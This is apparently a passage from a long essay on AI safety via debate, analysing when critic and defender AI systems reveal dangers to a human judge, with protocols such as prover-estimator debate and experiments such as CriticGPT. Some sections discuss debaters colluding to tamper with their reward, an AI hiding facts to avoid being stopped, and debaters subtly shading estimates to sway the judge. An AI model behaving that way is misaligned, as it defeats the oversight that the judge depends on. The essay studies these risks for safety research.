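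The experimental evidence for this theory is weak. Li and Schipper had participants play 15 rounds in which only quality varied. In the 16th round, they told either both players or only the seller about the feature. The 2017 draft reports less unravelling when the buyer was unaware, but the difference was only marginally significant. The results in the 2025 version of *Disclosure under Unawareness* are consistent with the theory, but they come from buyers who got confused when sellers naively mentioned the feature, whereas in the theory sellers profit by keeping quiet. The experiment does suggest that raising a new subject at the last moment can lead to poor decisions, which a critic would have to allow for.

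### Who gains by raising a new subject

Whether an informed party mentions something new depends on how doing so would affect its own position. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) models a client who hires a contractor but can't imagine all the costs he might face. In one example, the client is an economics professor having her house remodelled. The contractor can tell her about possible cost levels she hadn't considered before she offers him a choice of contracts.

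If she is unaware only of high costs, every contractor with those costs tells her, because otherwise none of her contracts would be worth accepting. With three cost levels, the cheaper contractors also want her to know, since they look better next to an expensive one. With more than three, some of the cheaper contractors may prefer to keep quiet, because she may concentrate on the expensive types and stop offering a contract that suits the cheaper ones. If she is unaware only of low costs, no contractor tells her, because knowing that the work could be done cheaply would make them all look worse to her, and the cheapest contractors can make more money from her uninformed offer.

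This last case resembles the vault, where the owner is unaware of something that the defender of the plan would rather keep hidden. Francetich and Schipper also describe earlier work by Filiz-Ozbay on an insurer who knows of risks that the customer has never thought about. The insurer has an incentive to mention only some of them in the contract.

One response is to pay for disclosure. Francetich and Schipper review a scheme by Piermont in which an expert reveals new considerations over several rounds and the decision-maker can offer a new contract after each. They also review one by Herweg and Schmidt for purchases where the seller may know of design flaws. A neutral arbitrator helps settle the matter, and nobody has to describe the possible flaws in advance. But this works only if everyone can verify a flaw afterwards, and Francetich and Schipper point out that in practice people often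 disagree. A truthful reporter would be a good arbitrator for any flaw that the owner can understand. The schemes still have to pay more for admitting a flaw than the person admitting it would gain from having the plan approved. With a rival, the owner can avoid calculating that payment, because someone else profits from revealing the flaw.

Elections provide the clearest model of rivalry under unawareness. Schipper and Woo (2019), in *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, assume that candidates can't lie about their positions but can be vague or leave out whole issues. Voters choose the candidate they expect to be closest to them on the issues that come up in the campaign. If candidates can send different messages to different voters, the election still has the outcome it would have if voters knew every issue and every position. Competition is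 needed to overcome unawareness but, as in the single-seller game, it isn't needed to resolve ordinary uncertainty about where candidates stand.

Schipper and Woo give examples in which the result fails because there is no competition, candidates can't target their messages, or voters can't work out what a message implies. If the problem is voters' limited reasoning, allowing candidates to talk about each other's positions restores the result. In presidential elections this works even if all messages are public, but in parliamentary elections candidates still need to target their messages.

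A critic that questions the reporter about the defender's plan is doing something like negative campaigning, except that the reporter settles the facts. So an owner who isn't good at interpreting silence could still benefit from the critic's questions. The need for targeting might matter if the overseer is a committee, since an objection that wins over one member could put off another. A committee that takes a simple majority vote on one plan seems closer to the presidential case, though Schipper and Woo didn't model committees that question AI systems.

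### Three conditions for a rival to help

The economic models suggest a test for whether a critic will bring up something that the overseer never considered. Let p be the chance that the overseer rejects the plan if the critic doesn't mention a particular harm, and q the chance if it does. The critic earns r when the overseer rejects the plan, and pays a cost c for raising the harm, which might reflect the overseer's time. It raises the harm only if

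r × (q − p) > c

This gives three conditions:

1. **The critic knows about the harm.** If the harm never occurs to it, it never makes the comparison.
2. **It gains by raising the harm.** The reward r has to be large enough, and it has to depend on a verdict that the harm would change.
3. **It can express the harm.** If the overseer can't understand the objection, q is no higher than p and there is nothing to gain.

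Suppose the owner has a 10% chance of rejecting the argon plan for other reasons, and an 80% chance after hearing that nobody could breathe in the vault. If the critic gains 1 when the plan is rejected and loses 0.05 for raising the breathing problem, then raising it is worth 0.65 to the critic on average. The same arithmetic applies to the defender when the owner is unaware of a reason to accept a plan.

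Since the critic can check its suspicions with the reporter, finding a harm depends mostly on searching widely enough. Opposed views may encourage a more thorough search. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) study an adviser who wants the same outcomes as the decision-maker but starts with different beliefs about the facts. The more the two disagree, the harder the adviser works to gather information, but the less of it the adviser shares. A critic might behave the same way, in which case the defender is useful for supplying what the critic leaves out.

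Adding more critics doesn't always help. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that when disclosing facts is costly, each informed party has less reason to reveal anything if others are likely to, and an additional party can leave the decision-maker worse off. For a similar but simpler case, suppose that two critics each earn 1 if the owner rejects the plan, regardless of who persuaded them, and that raising the problem with the air costs 0.2 and always leads to rejection. A single critic would always raise it, for a net gain of 0.8. With two, each is tempted to wait for the other. If they choose independently and use the same strategy, in equilibrium each stays silent 20% of the time, so neither speaks 4% of the time. Rewarding only the critic who raised the flaw would remove the temptation.

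The three kinds of unknown unknown fail different conditions:

| Kind | Can the critic know? | Can it gain? | Can it express the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unasked question, such as whether a guard could breathe | Yes | Yes, if its reward depends on rejection | Yes |
| Inexpressible harm, such as control by machines the owner can't conceive of | Possibly | Only through a consequence the owner understands | No |
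| Harm unknown to every system, such as the toxic sealant | No | No | The owner would understand it, but nobody can report it |

Rivalry is best suited to raising questions the owner didn't think to ask. It can still fail if the critic shares the planner's blind spots, but the owner doesn't need to learn any new concepts, and the answer matters to them immediately. If a harm can't be expressed in terms the owner understands, even a critic that knows everything and has a strong incentive to win can't explain it, unless the harm has a familiar consequence that the owner would recognise in time.

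If nobody knows that the sealant is toxic, nobody can gain by revealing it. But a critic could still win by showing that the sealant is untested, if the owner rejects plans with untested materials. The defender will presumably reply that the owner already accepts many untested things, and the owner then has to decide how much to value caution.

A critic also has no reason to reveal everything it knows. If it wins by objecting to the plan's effect on the neighbour's water supply, the owner correctly rejects the plan without hearing about the air. If the planner then fixes the water problem but leaves the argon, the revised plan needs its own debate, in which the air becomes the critic's best objection. An owner who treated the first debate as a complete list of faults would approve the revised plan and endanger the guard.

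### A flaw that both plans share

The second condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose the planner offers two plans, A and B, and the owner asks two debaters to argue about which is better. Both plans fill the vault with argon. This would be unsurprising, since the same planner searched for both and argon is good at keeping thieves out.

Suppose the owner would value plan A at 60 and plan B at 50, and would subtract 100 from each on learning about the air. Plan A would still be ahead, at −40 against −50. If the owner has to pick one, neither debater can improve its chances by mentioning the air. Gentzkow and Kamenica's requirement fails here because no informed party wants the true state known, even though the two debaters' interests are completely opposed.

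Letting the owner reject both plans may not help, because it depends on what the debaters get when that happens. Suppose that one debater has a 70% chance of winning, the other has a 30% chance, and mentioning the air would certainly lead the owner to reject both plans:

| Result if the owner rejects both plans | Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Who gains by mentioning the air |
|---|---|---|---|
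| Not allowed, the owner must pick one | Stays at 0.7 | Stays at 0.3 | Nobody |
| Both debaters lose | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 | Nobody |
| A draw, worth half a win to each | Falls to 0.5 | Rises to 0.5 | The weaker debater |

Punishing both debaters for defending dangerous plans gives both a strong reason to hide the danger. Calling a draw is better because a debater who expects to lose will look for a way to bring down both plans. But evenly matched debaters each expect a score of 0.5 whether or not the air comes up, so neither gains by raising it. Debaters that train against copies of themselves will often be evenly matched.

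The more reliable solution is to reward somebody for rejection. A critic that earns 1 for each plan the owner rejects would earn 2 by pointing out the problem with the air, so a shared flaw becomes the most valuable one to find. Holding a separate debate about whether to accept each plan has much the same effect. In Irving and colleagues' game, a question like "Should the owner accept this plan?" already gives one side a reason to argue for rejection, while "Which of these plans is better?" does not. The owner could also have a debater argue for leaving the vault as it is. This makes the air relevant again, because an ordinary vault contains some.

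Schipper and Woo's elections have the same limitation. If both candidates hold the same unpopular position on an issue that voters haven't considered, raising the issue wouldn't normally change which candidate is closer to each voter. Voters could elect the candidate they would have chosen with full awareness and still never learn about the issue. The theorem guarantees the right choice only between the candidates who are standing, so it doesn't help voters who would have wanted someone else.

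### Rewards that break the game

*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a forum post about Irving and colleagues' proposal, argues that debate must be zero-sum, meaning one side's gain always equals the other's loss, if people are relying on it to check whether an AI system's answers are safe. The post also argues that some well-meant changes would undermine debate, such as penalising both debaters when the debate is inconclusive or rewarding both when they both propose a good solution. These rules would probably improve discussions between people.

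In the post's main example, a debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The example's arithmetic holds if the 5% means five percentage points, gained only when the judge follows the argument. Suppose the debater would otherwise win half the time. After raising the flaw, it wins 55% of the 90% of debates in which the judge isn't confused, or 49.5% overall. If a confused judge declares a draw, which counts as half a win, the debater's total rises to 54.5%, so it should speak up. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, its total is only 49.5%, so it should keep quiet.

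By the same arithmetic, a debater with less than a 45% chance of winning would still raise the flaw despite the penalty. But deterring a strong critic is harmful, because the dangers an owner hasn't considered often take some explaining. The argon debate needed several questions about normal operation, power cuts and backup batteries before the danger was clear. A developer who penalised confusing debates would train the critic to stick to simpler subjects.

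More generally, the post argues that unless their rewards are fully opposed, debaters must weigh exposing each other's flaws against keeping their combined reward high. It recommends imagining the debaters as greedy, extremely clever people and being wary of any rule that would give them a conflict of interest.

The replies raise a harder problem. Zero-sum rules don't guarantee that the debaters have zero-sum goals. One commenter imagines two AI systems that each want a high voltage in a wire in their own circuitry. The judge rewards the winner by sending a pulse to its wire, so the systems look like perfect rivals. But they could work together to persuade the judge to open their cases and attach both wires to a powerful electricity supply. Training could also leave the debaters with slightly different goals that always agreed during training, such as a finger touching the button and a current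 flowing beneath it. Both might then favour a strange outcome that gives each what it wants.

The poster agreed that these are real problems but thought they were mostly separate. Developers have to stop any advanced AI system from tampering with its reward, whether or not it has an opponent, and the poster thought it was a mistake to rely on a rival for this. A rival can reasonably be expected to help with a narrower job, such as protecting the judge from manipulation within the debate. Another commenter was more pessimistic and argued that an AI system that wanted anything at all might debate well just to survive. Anyone counting on it to care only about winning would then already be in deep trouble. Such a system would also keep quiet about any fact that might lead the owner to stop using debaters.

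Two people with exactly opposed goals can still favor the same action if their beliefs differ. In the poster's example, someone who hates you thinks that something is poison, while you think it is chocolate, so both of you are happy for you to eat it. In the vault, the critic might expect a question about air to reassure the owner, while the defender expects it to alarm them, so neither asks it. If both had private access to the reporter, they would agree about whether a guard could breathe, but they could still disagree about how the owner would react to the answer.

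The poster had assumed that the debaters were copies of each other, which would eliminate most disagreements of this sort. Copies would also be equally capable, which one commenter thought was necessary. But as the poster acknowledged, equal ability and symmetrical rules don't make the two sides' tasks equally hard, because some false claims may be easier to argue for than against.

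## Flaws that cannot be shown and alarms that are false

A critic may know that a plan is dangerous and have every reason to say so, but still lose because it can't show the judge which part of the defender's argument is wrong. A critic may also win by showing the judge something true and frightening that doesn't make the plan unsafe. A truthful reporter can often help a critic that has found a real danger, but it can't prevent the frightening answers, because they are true.

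### One bad joint in 64

Suppose the argon reaches the vault through a pipe that runs under a neighbour's house and has 64 welded joints. The defender claims that no gas will leak into the house because each joint is sound. Both debaters have worked out from the amount of gas ordered in the plan that exactly one joint must leak, but neither can tell which.

Under the stricter rules from the physics debates, each round narrows the dispute and the judge decides the whole debate on the last point. The critic disputes half of the joints, then half of those, until one joint is left after six choices, and the owner inspects it. That joint has a 1 in 64 chance of being the leaking one, so the defender wins more than 98% of the time even though the claim is false.

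*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) uses the term "obfuscated argument" for one whose conclusion both debaters know is false, but whose few bad steps are hidden among so many good ones that neither debater can find them. The critic can honestly say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The owner can't solve this by distrusting long arguments. If the pipe were sound, a dishonest critic could make the same speech about a leak it couldn't locate. In both debates the owner hears a long argument, a vague objection and a report that one joint is fine. To have a 95% chance of catching a real leak this way, the owner would need about 190 debates, and inspecting all 64 joints would take less work. Barnes and Christiano similarly conclude that, with enough resources for that many checks, the debaters could write out their whole arguments for a checker to read.

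A debater can use formal logic to build such an argument for any false claim, F. It picks a statement A that it thinks has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A then F", which together imply F. In formal logic, "if A then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Exactly one of the two assertions is therefore false, and finding out which requires settling whether A is true. The debater then defends each assertion the same way, with a new statement. Two rounds produce four assertions, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds produce 1,024 assertions.

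Sometimes the honest debater can answer an argument without finding its flaw. A quick test can show that a huge number isn't prime even though nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that the number has no factor below some point and none above it. The honest debater couldn't say which claim was false, but it might persuade the judge that factors are hard to find and errors in the primality test are not. The judge would then give less weight to the failure to find a factor. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't expect this example to cause trouble, but they worry about arguments that don't look suspicious to a judge.

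The researchers found they could build obfuscated arguments for all of the physics questions they were studying. The honest arguments were also long, and two of them already had about 30 steps each when less than half written out. The widest disagreement on any final step was between near certainty and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, one of the researchers replied that they hadn't tested this systematically.

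The finding lowered their hopes for debate, and they now think that with realistic debaters, judges can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, where a debater can write out a complete argument and a judge can quickly check it with some random sampling. MA is much smaller than NEXP, which debate with cross-examination reaches only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. The limit is severe because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument that is short in an AI system's own terms can become far too long to write out in steps that a person can judge.

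### When the reporter can find the leak

With a truthful reporter, the critic can privately ask about each of the 64 joints. If the planner knows which one leaks, the critic will find it and show the owner the reporter's answer. If the planner knows only that argon will collect under the neighbour's floor, the critic can ask, "Will argon get into the house?" The reporter will say yes, so the defender's 64 claims will no longer matter.

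Asking about the conclusion also exposes doubts that seem harmless individually. Suppose the planner gives each joint a 99% chance of being sound, independently of the others. The reporter's answer about any one joint will sound reassuring, but the chance that all 64 are sound is only 53%.

The reporter is less useful if the planner doesn't know that anything leaks, or if the dispute is about a question that a narrow reporter needn't answer, such as whether the plan is acceptable overall. A defender could offer hundreds of claims to support the conclusion that it is. A critic that had seen many similar plans go wrong might be sure that this conclusion was false without being able to fault any single claim. Barnes and Christiano describe human experts in the same position, whose confidence comes from experience that they can't turn into steps a layperson could check.

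A second truthful reporter attached to the critic would help here. It could confirm that the critic is 95% sure the argument contains a flaw. A dishonest critic could make the same claim about a sound argument, but its reporter would reveal that the critic didn't believe the claim. The owner would still have to decide how much weight to give the critic's unexplained belief.

### Prover-estimator debate

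Two recent designs try to deal with obfuscated arguments without a truthful reporter. The rules above favour the defender because the critic has to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shifts that burden. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but the other debater, Bob the estimator, doesn't have to object to any of them. He estimates how likely they are to be true, and Alice earns points by finding errors in his probabilities.

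1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob's probability agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains points if she predicted the direction of the change and loses points if she predicted the opposite.
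4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 on it.
5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining subclaim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the human's answer and whether she called the direction correctly.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

The leaking pipe shows why this helps. For simplicity, suppose Alice lists all 64 joints at once and the owner inspects the one she picks. Bob knows that one joint leaks but not which, so he says that the pipe can't be sound and gives each joint a 63/64 chance of being sound. Alice, who doesn't know which joint leaks either, picks one and says his figure is too low. She gains 1/64 in the 63 cases out of 64 where the joint is sound and loses 63/64 in the one where it leaks, so her average gain is zero. If she knew which joint leaked, she could gain a lot by saying that Bob's figure for it was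 too high, but that would expose the leak.

If the pipe is sound and Bob gives the same probabilities, Alice gains 1/64 whichever joint she picks. So honesty is rewarded, but only slightly. Training on such a weak signal would take a great many debates, and even more for longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need arguments to be stable. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing. For the pipe, ρ is 64, because a 1% chance of error in each joint can mean up to a 64% chance of error overall.

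For a debate d rounds deep, they prove two results:

- **Honesty can win.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her breakdown is ρ-stable, honest play earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computing power Bob has.
- **Dishonesty can be held in check.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. He needs only a limited multiple of her computing power.

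The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round. A Bob who lies consistently can make Alice lose points for several rounds, but when his probabilities are checked against a human judgement, or he has to contradict himself to avoid that check, she wins back more than she lost.

The second result doesn't need stability, so the protocol fails safely when an argument is fragile. Buhl and colleagues say the protocol returns no answer in such cases, which they don't count as a false answer. But the vault's owner would probably reject a plan if the protocol gave no answer. A sound pipe whose safety depends on all 64 joints would look as bad as a leaking one, so the owner would lose a good plan.

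The computing power Bob needs also grows by a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so Alice would have to divide the 64 joints into small groups over several rounds. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still get a particular verdict wrong. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the true answers at every step, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability incorrectly.

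### Arguments that can survive a mistake

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but she also says which of them are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, and if he is right, she loses at once. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random and they repeat the process on it. After d rounds, a human judges the remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was correct.

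Bob needs to know only how many mistakes it would take to overturn the conclusion, which he can work out from the structure of the argument without knowing where the mistake is. He gives each subclaim a weight, keeping the total as small as possible while ensuring that any set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total is ρ, which Li and colleagues show is equivalent to the stability measure in prover-estimator debate. If the conclusion is false and Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one.

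Li and colleagues' main example is a claim that holds if most published papers support it. The table compares two versions of this claim with two arguments about the vault.

| Alice's argument | Mistakes needed to overturn it | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim, if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 joints are sound, so no gas leaks | 1 | 64 | At least 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | At least 1 in 50 |
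| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | About 4 | At least about 1 in 4 |
| Nine oxygen alarms all work, and one is enough to warn the guard | 9 | 1 | Certain |

If the debaters agree in advance on a limit of 4, Alice can't use the argument about the joints. She would need a different argument, or the planner would need a better plan, such as one that adds several gas detectors under the house. This seems like a good incentive, since engineers already try to avoid designs in which a single failure is fatal.

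Each debate has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching a false answer, where d is the number of rounds, so the owner has to repeat the debate. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that chance is at least 1 in 64, and 300 debates have a 99% chance of catching the false answer. Although 300 debates is a lot, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements if each claim has 99 subclaims.

The guarantee holds for every question where Alice can answer the subclaims and find a breakdown with a low ρ. If she can do both and is honest, she wins whatever Bob does. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for each side regardless of what the other does, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only that, for each strategy Alice might choose, some Bob can respond well. Li and colleagues think this stronger guarantee should make training more stable.

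They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgements only by asking for them one at a time, because it will need on the order of ρ^d judgements. A truthful reporter might get around this by answering questions higher up in the argument, as it did when the critic asked about gas in the house instead of the joints. Each round that the reporter makes unnecessary divides the number of debates by ρ.

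But the theorem assumes that human judgements are always right. If the judge in the example wrongly ruled against Alice in one debate in 1,000, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 300 debates 26% of the time, and with enough debates she would almost certainly lose one.

### Five thousand chances to frighten the owner

A critic with a truthful reporter has many more than 300 chances. Suppose the plan is safe, but each question has a 0.1% chance of getting a truthful answer that would frighten the owner into rejecting it. If the critic searches 5,000 independent questions, the chance of finding at least one such answer is

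1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99%

On average it will find five, and it can show the owner the most alarming one. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, no more than about one question in 100,000 could have a frightening answer.

An assistant that asked ten questions at random would have only a 1% chance of causing a false alarm. The critic does worse because it searches until it finds an alarming answer and then shows only that one, just as a defender can show only the reassuring answers. The owner may not realise how weak this evidence is. Suppose that 10% of plans are harmful, and that one question in 100 gets an alarming answer if the plan is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 if it is safe. If a single random question gets an alarming answer, the chance that the plan is harmful rises from 10% to 53%. If the answer comes from a critic that searched 5,000 questions, the chance stays at about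 10%, because the critic would almost certainly have found an alarming answer whether the plan was harmful or safe.

Real questions aren't independent. "Is argon dangerous to breathe?" and "Has argon ever killed anyone?" are nearly the same question, so 5,000 questions might amount to only 500 independent ones, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm to 39%. But a trained critic doesn't search at random. If it has learnt which subjects frighten people and 1% of its questions get a frightening answer, 500 independent questions are enough to bring the chance back to 99%. It can also learn which wording works best. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies that problem separately, using debates that hold the facts fixed and vary the style.

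More capable critics could make false alarms a bigger problem. Once a critic can find nearly every serious danger, extra searching uncovers few new ones but keeps turning up frightening answers about safe plans.

### Training an AI to raise caveats

Doubt does much less harm when people are labelling the reporter's training data. Christiano and colleagues propose training an AI critic to raise caveats about confident labels at this stage, so that people leave out the doubtful cases.

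Christiano and colleagues don't mind if this happens often, as long as a reasonable number of cases remain in which people are extremely confident. If people start with a million cases and caveats remove 95% of them, 50,000 are left. Christiano and colleagues imagine that an efficient reporter might need only 10,000. An unnecessary caveat wastes one example, but an unnecessary alarm in the vault makes the owner reject a good plan. If a critic made the owner reject 95% of safe plans, there would be little reason to have a planner.

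The proposal still needs a critic that doesn't cast doubt on every case. Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that a critic might be able to make people doubt anything. Such a critic could remove all the data or leave only the cases that suited it. If they trained the critic with debate, as they suggest, the rules of that debate would have to stop it from manufacturing doubt, which is the problem the vault's owner already has.

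### Rebuttals, stakes and limits

The most natural protection is to let the defender rebut. This works well against individual alarms, such as the one raised by the question about past argon deaths, but the critic can search for an alarm that survives rebuttal. If the defender can dispel 90% of the frightening answers, the critic still has a 39% chance of finding one that the defender can't dispel. Dispelling 99% of them would reduce that chance to 5%.

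Rebuttal also makes it harder to raise real but unlikely flaws. Suppose again that a good plan is worth 10 to the owner, a harmful one −100 and a rejected one 0. The owner should reject any plan with more than about a 9% chance of causing harm. Now suppose a plan has five separate flaws, each with a 2% chance of killing someone. If the critic raises one, the defender can truthfully reply that this flaw has a 98% chance of causing no harm, and the owner should accept that risk if it is the only one. Together, the five flaws have a 9.6% chance of killing someone, which is enough to reject the plan. If the critic is limited to one line of argument, the owner won't learn this.

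Another option is to penalize the critic for failed challenges. If it gains 1 when the owner rejects the plan and loses s when a challenge fails, it should challenge only if its chance of success is above s / (1 + s), which is 50% for s = 1 and 10% for s = 1/9. But if the owner's verdict decides whether a challenge has succeeded, the penalty discourages unpersuasive challenges, whether or not the danger is real. With s = 1, a vivid false story about argon deaths with an 80% chance of persuading the owner would be worth the risk. A complicated explanation of a real danger with a 30% chance of persuading the owner would be worth it only if s were below about 0.43.

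Stakes work better when something other than the judge's reaction settles the dispute. In one version of doubly-efficient debate, one debater estimates the probability of each step, and the other can stop the debate once to challenge an estimate. The judge then takes many fresh samples to check the estimate, and the challenger loses if it was close enough. This punishes invented errors, but it would do little about false alarms from a truthful reporter, because every fact in them would pass the check.

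Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can also shade its estimates slightly in every round without losing, because a challenge to any single estimate would fail. The verdict stays correct, but the debater can use the pattern of shading to influence what the judge learns about other matters, and the amount of information it conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose also checking for a consistent bias across several rounds, which gives the judge more work.

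A less careful rule could also make the verdict wrong. Suppose the rule for the pipe allowed errors of one percentage point. The defender could say that each joint had a 99.9% chance of being sound when the true chance was 99%. No single exaggeration would be worth challenging, but together they would make the pipe appear to have a 94% chance of being sound instead of 53%.

Barnes and Christiano use a milder kind of stake called a recursion payment. A debater gives up a little of its score to choose which part of the argument to examine next, and the debate ends if neither debater will do so. This stops a dishonest debater from raising the same point forever. But in the original pipe debate, the critic has only a 1 in 64 chance of reaching the leak, so it shouldn't give up more than 1/64 of the value of a win to continue. Even a modest recursion payment would therefore end the debate before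 the critic finds the leak.

Limiting the number of challenges involves a similar tradeoff. A limit on how many answers the critic can show the owner does little to prevent false alarms, since one answer may be enough to cause one, and it does more harm to real objections. In the argon debate, the critic needed answers about both power cuts and breathing, and would have lost if it could show only one. A limit on how many questions the critic can privately ask the reporter works better. If each question has a 0.1% chance of producing a false alarm, 50 questions have only about a 5% chance of producing one. But if only one question in 1,000 would reveal a real danger, a critic asking 50 at random would also find that danger only about 5% of the time. This limit is most useful when the critic already has a good idea of where to look.

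| Rule | Chance that a safe plan triggers a false alarm | Real flaws it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99% | None |
| Rebuttals that dispel 90% of alarms | 39% | Small risks that matter only when added together |
| Rebuttals that dispel 99% of alarms | 5% | The same small risks |
| A stake equal to the reward for winning | Depends on how persuasive the alarms are | Flaws with less than a 50% chance of persuading the owner |
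| A limit of 50 private questions | 5% | Dangers that few questions would reveal |

These figures assume 5,000 independent questions, except in the last row, and a 0.1% chance of a frightening answer to each.

Part of the trouble is that the critic either wins or loses. Barnes and Christiano point out that if a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater that says 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98% of the time. They therefore suggest scoring debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities. Under one standard rule, a debater's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so the honest debater averages about −0.10 and the exaggerator −0.18. A critic scored this way could report a 2% risk without pretending it was decisive, and the owner could add up the risks. But developers would need to know the outcomes to train it, and a score for accuracy doesn't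 by itself reward the critic for thinking of a new risk.

The owner could also give the critic a harmless plan to attack. If the critic can search 5,000 questions about an ordinary vault that people have used safely for years and find an equally frightening answer, its alarm about the argon plan is weak evidence. This comparison doesn't change the critic's reward, so it doesn't discourage the critic from speaking. The owner might still wrongly dismiss a real danger because it sounded no worse than the false alarms about the ordinary vault.

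## Experiments with AI critics and debaters

Critics and debaters can miss real dangers or raise false ones, and researchers have measured both kinds of error. The results depend heavily on what the judge knows beforehand. If the judge is given two answers and has to pick one, the experiment tests whether debate helps people choose between answers, but not whether anyone will bring up a subject the judge has overlooked, which is what the vault's owner needs.

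In a small experiment in their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues had debaters reveal parts of an image to help a limited judge classify it. Two years after the physics debates, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns between people didn't help judges answer reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues got better results with strong human debaters, but not with GPT-4 debaters. Other researchers had tried the simpler method of having a model point out flaws to a person.

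### Hidden flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid labellers to write as many different criticisms as they could of summaries that each answered a question about a passage of text. Some labellers worked alone, while others also saw eight criticisms from a language model, ranked by the model's own estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt or edit them.

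Some summaries came from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded what it was. The labellers had to find it themselves, so this comes close to a test of discovery. Those working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, and those with the model's help found it 45% of the time (each ±5 points). The model helped labellers find about a quarter of the flaws they would otherwise have missed, but they still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Two people working separately would find about 47% between them if their misses were unrelated. Their misses probably overlap, so the model perhaps helped a little more than a second person would have.

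The model's help didn't seem to make the labellers much less accurate. The people who had hidden the flaws also checked the other criticisms, and judged 71% of those written with help to be valid, against 73% of those written without it. But with help, the labellers found 0.24 valid criticisms per summary that were new to the checkers, against 0.18 without, a difference within the margin of error.

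Most of the extra criticisms were minor, and the largest group concerned things the summary had left out. This is encouraging for the vault, where the problem is also an omission. However, the labellers could read the passage, and the whole task took ten minutes at most. The model had also learnt by imitating criticisms that labellers wrote, so Saunders and colleagues thought it unlikely to produce one that no labeller would have written. It could still help labellers notice things they had missed but might otherwise have noticed themselves.

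It is harder to say how often the model caused false alarms. When labellers worked alone on summaries the model had written, they criticised 54% and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With the model's help, they criticised 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. Some of the lower ratings were presumably fair, but Saunders and colleagues had no independent record of which summaries were good. They concede that a misleading criticism of a good summary may look like a fair criticism of a bad one.

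### Flaws a model recognises but doesn't state

A critic may detect a flaw without being able to put it into words. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to each question, then choosing the better answer in two ways. The first used the model's estimates of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The second used a person's judgments of whether the model's criticism of each answer was valid and how serious it was. If the estimates pick better answers than the criticisms do, the model has information about flaws that its criticisms leave out.

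On the summaries, the estimates picked better answers than the criticisms did, and the gap was about as large for big models as for small ones. Estimates also did better on a logic puzzle, but criticisms did better on addition and on school reading tests. Saunders and colleagues expect the gap to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks.

The gap has more than one possible explanation. A model might recognise a careless labeller's writing style and give the summary a low score without detecting any particular flaw. However, the criticisms had a small advantage, because a person checked them and the model could try out guesses. In the vault, a critic with a gap like this might rate the argon plan as dangerous but object only to something trivial. A truthful reporter attached to the critic could reveal this rating, but the owner would still not know to ask about the air.

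### Bugs in computer code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The contractors tested their bugs against an existing critic and aimed to keep those it missed at least once in three tries. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learnt to write critiques that would earn high ratings.

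For comparison, contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT wrote their own reviews. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did, and raters preferred critiques from models more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques 63% of the time. The contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the relevant programming libraries, and some bugs were hard to find.

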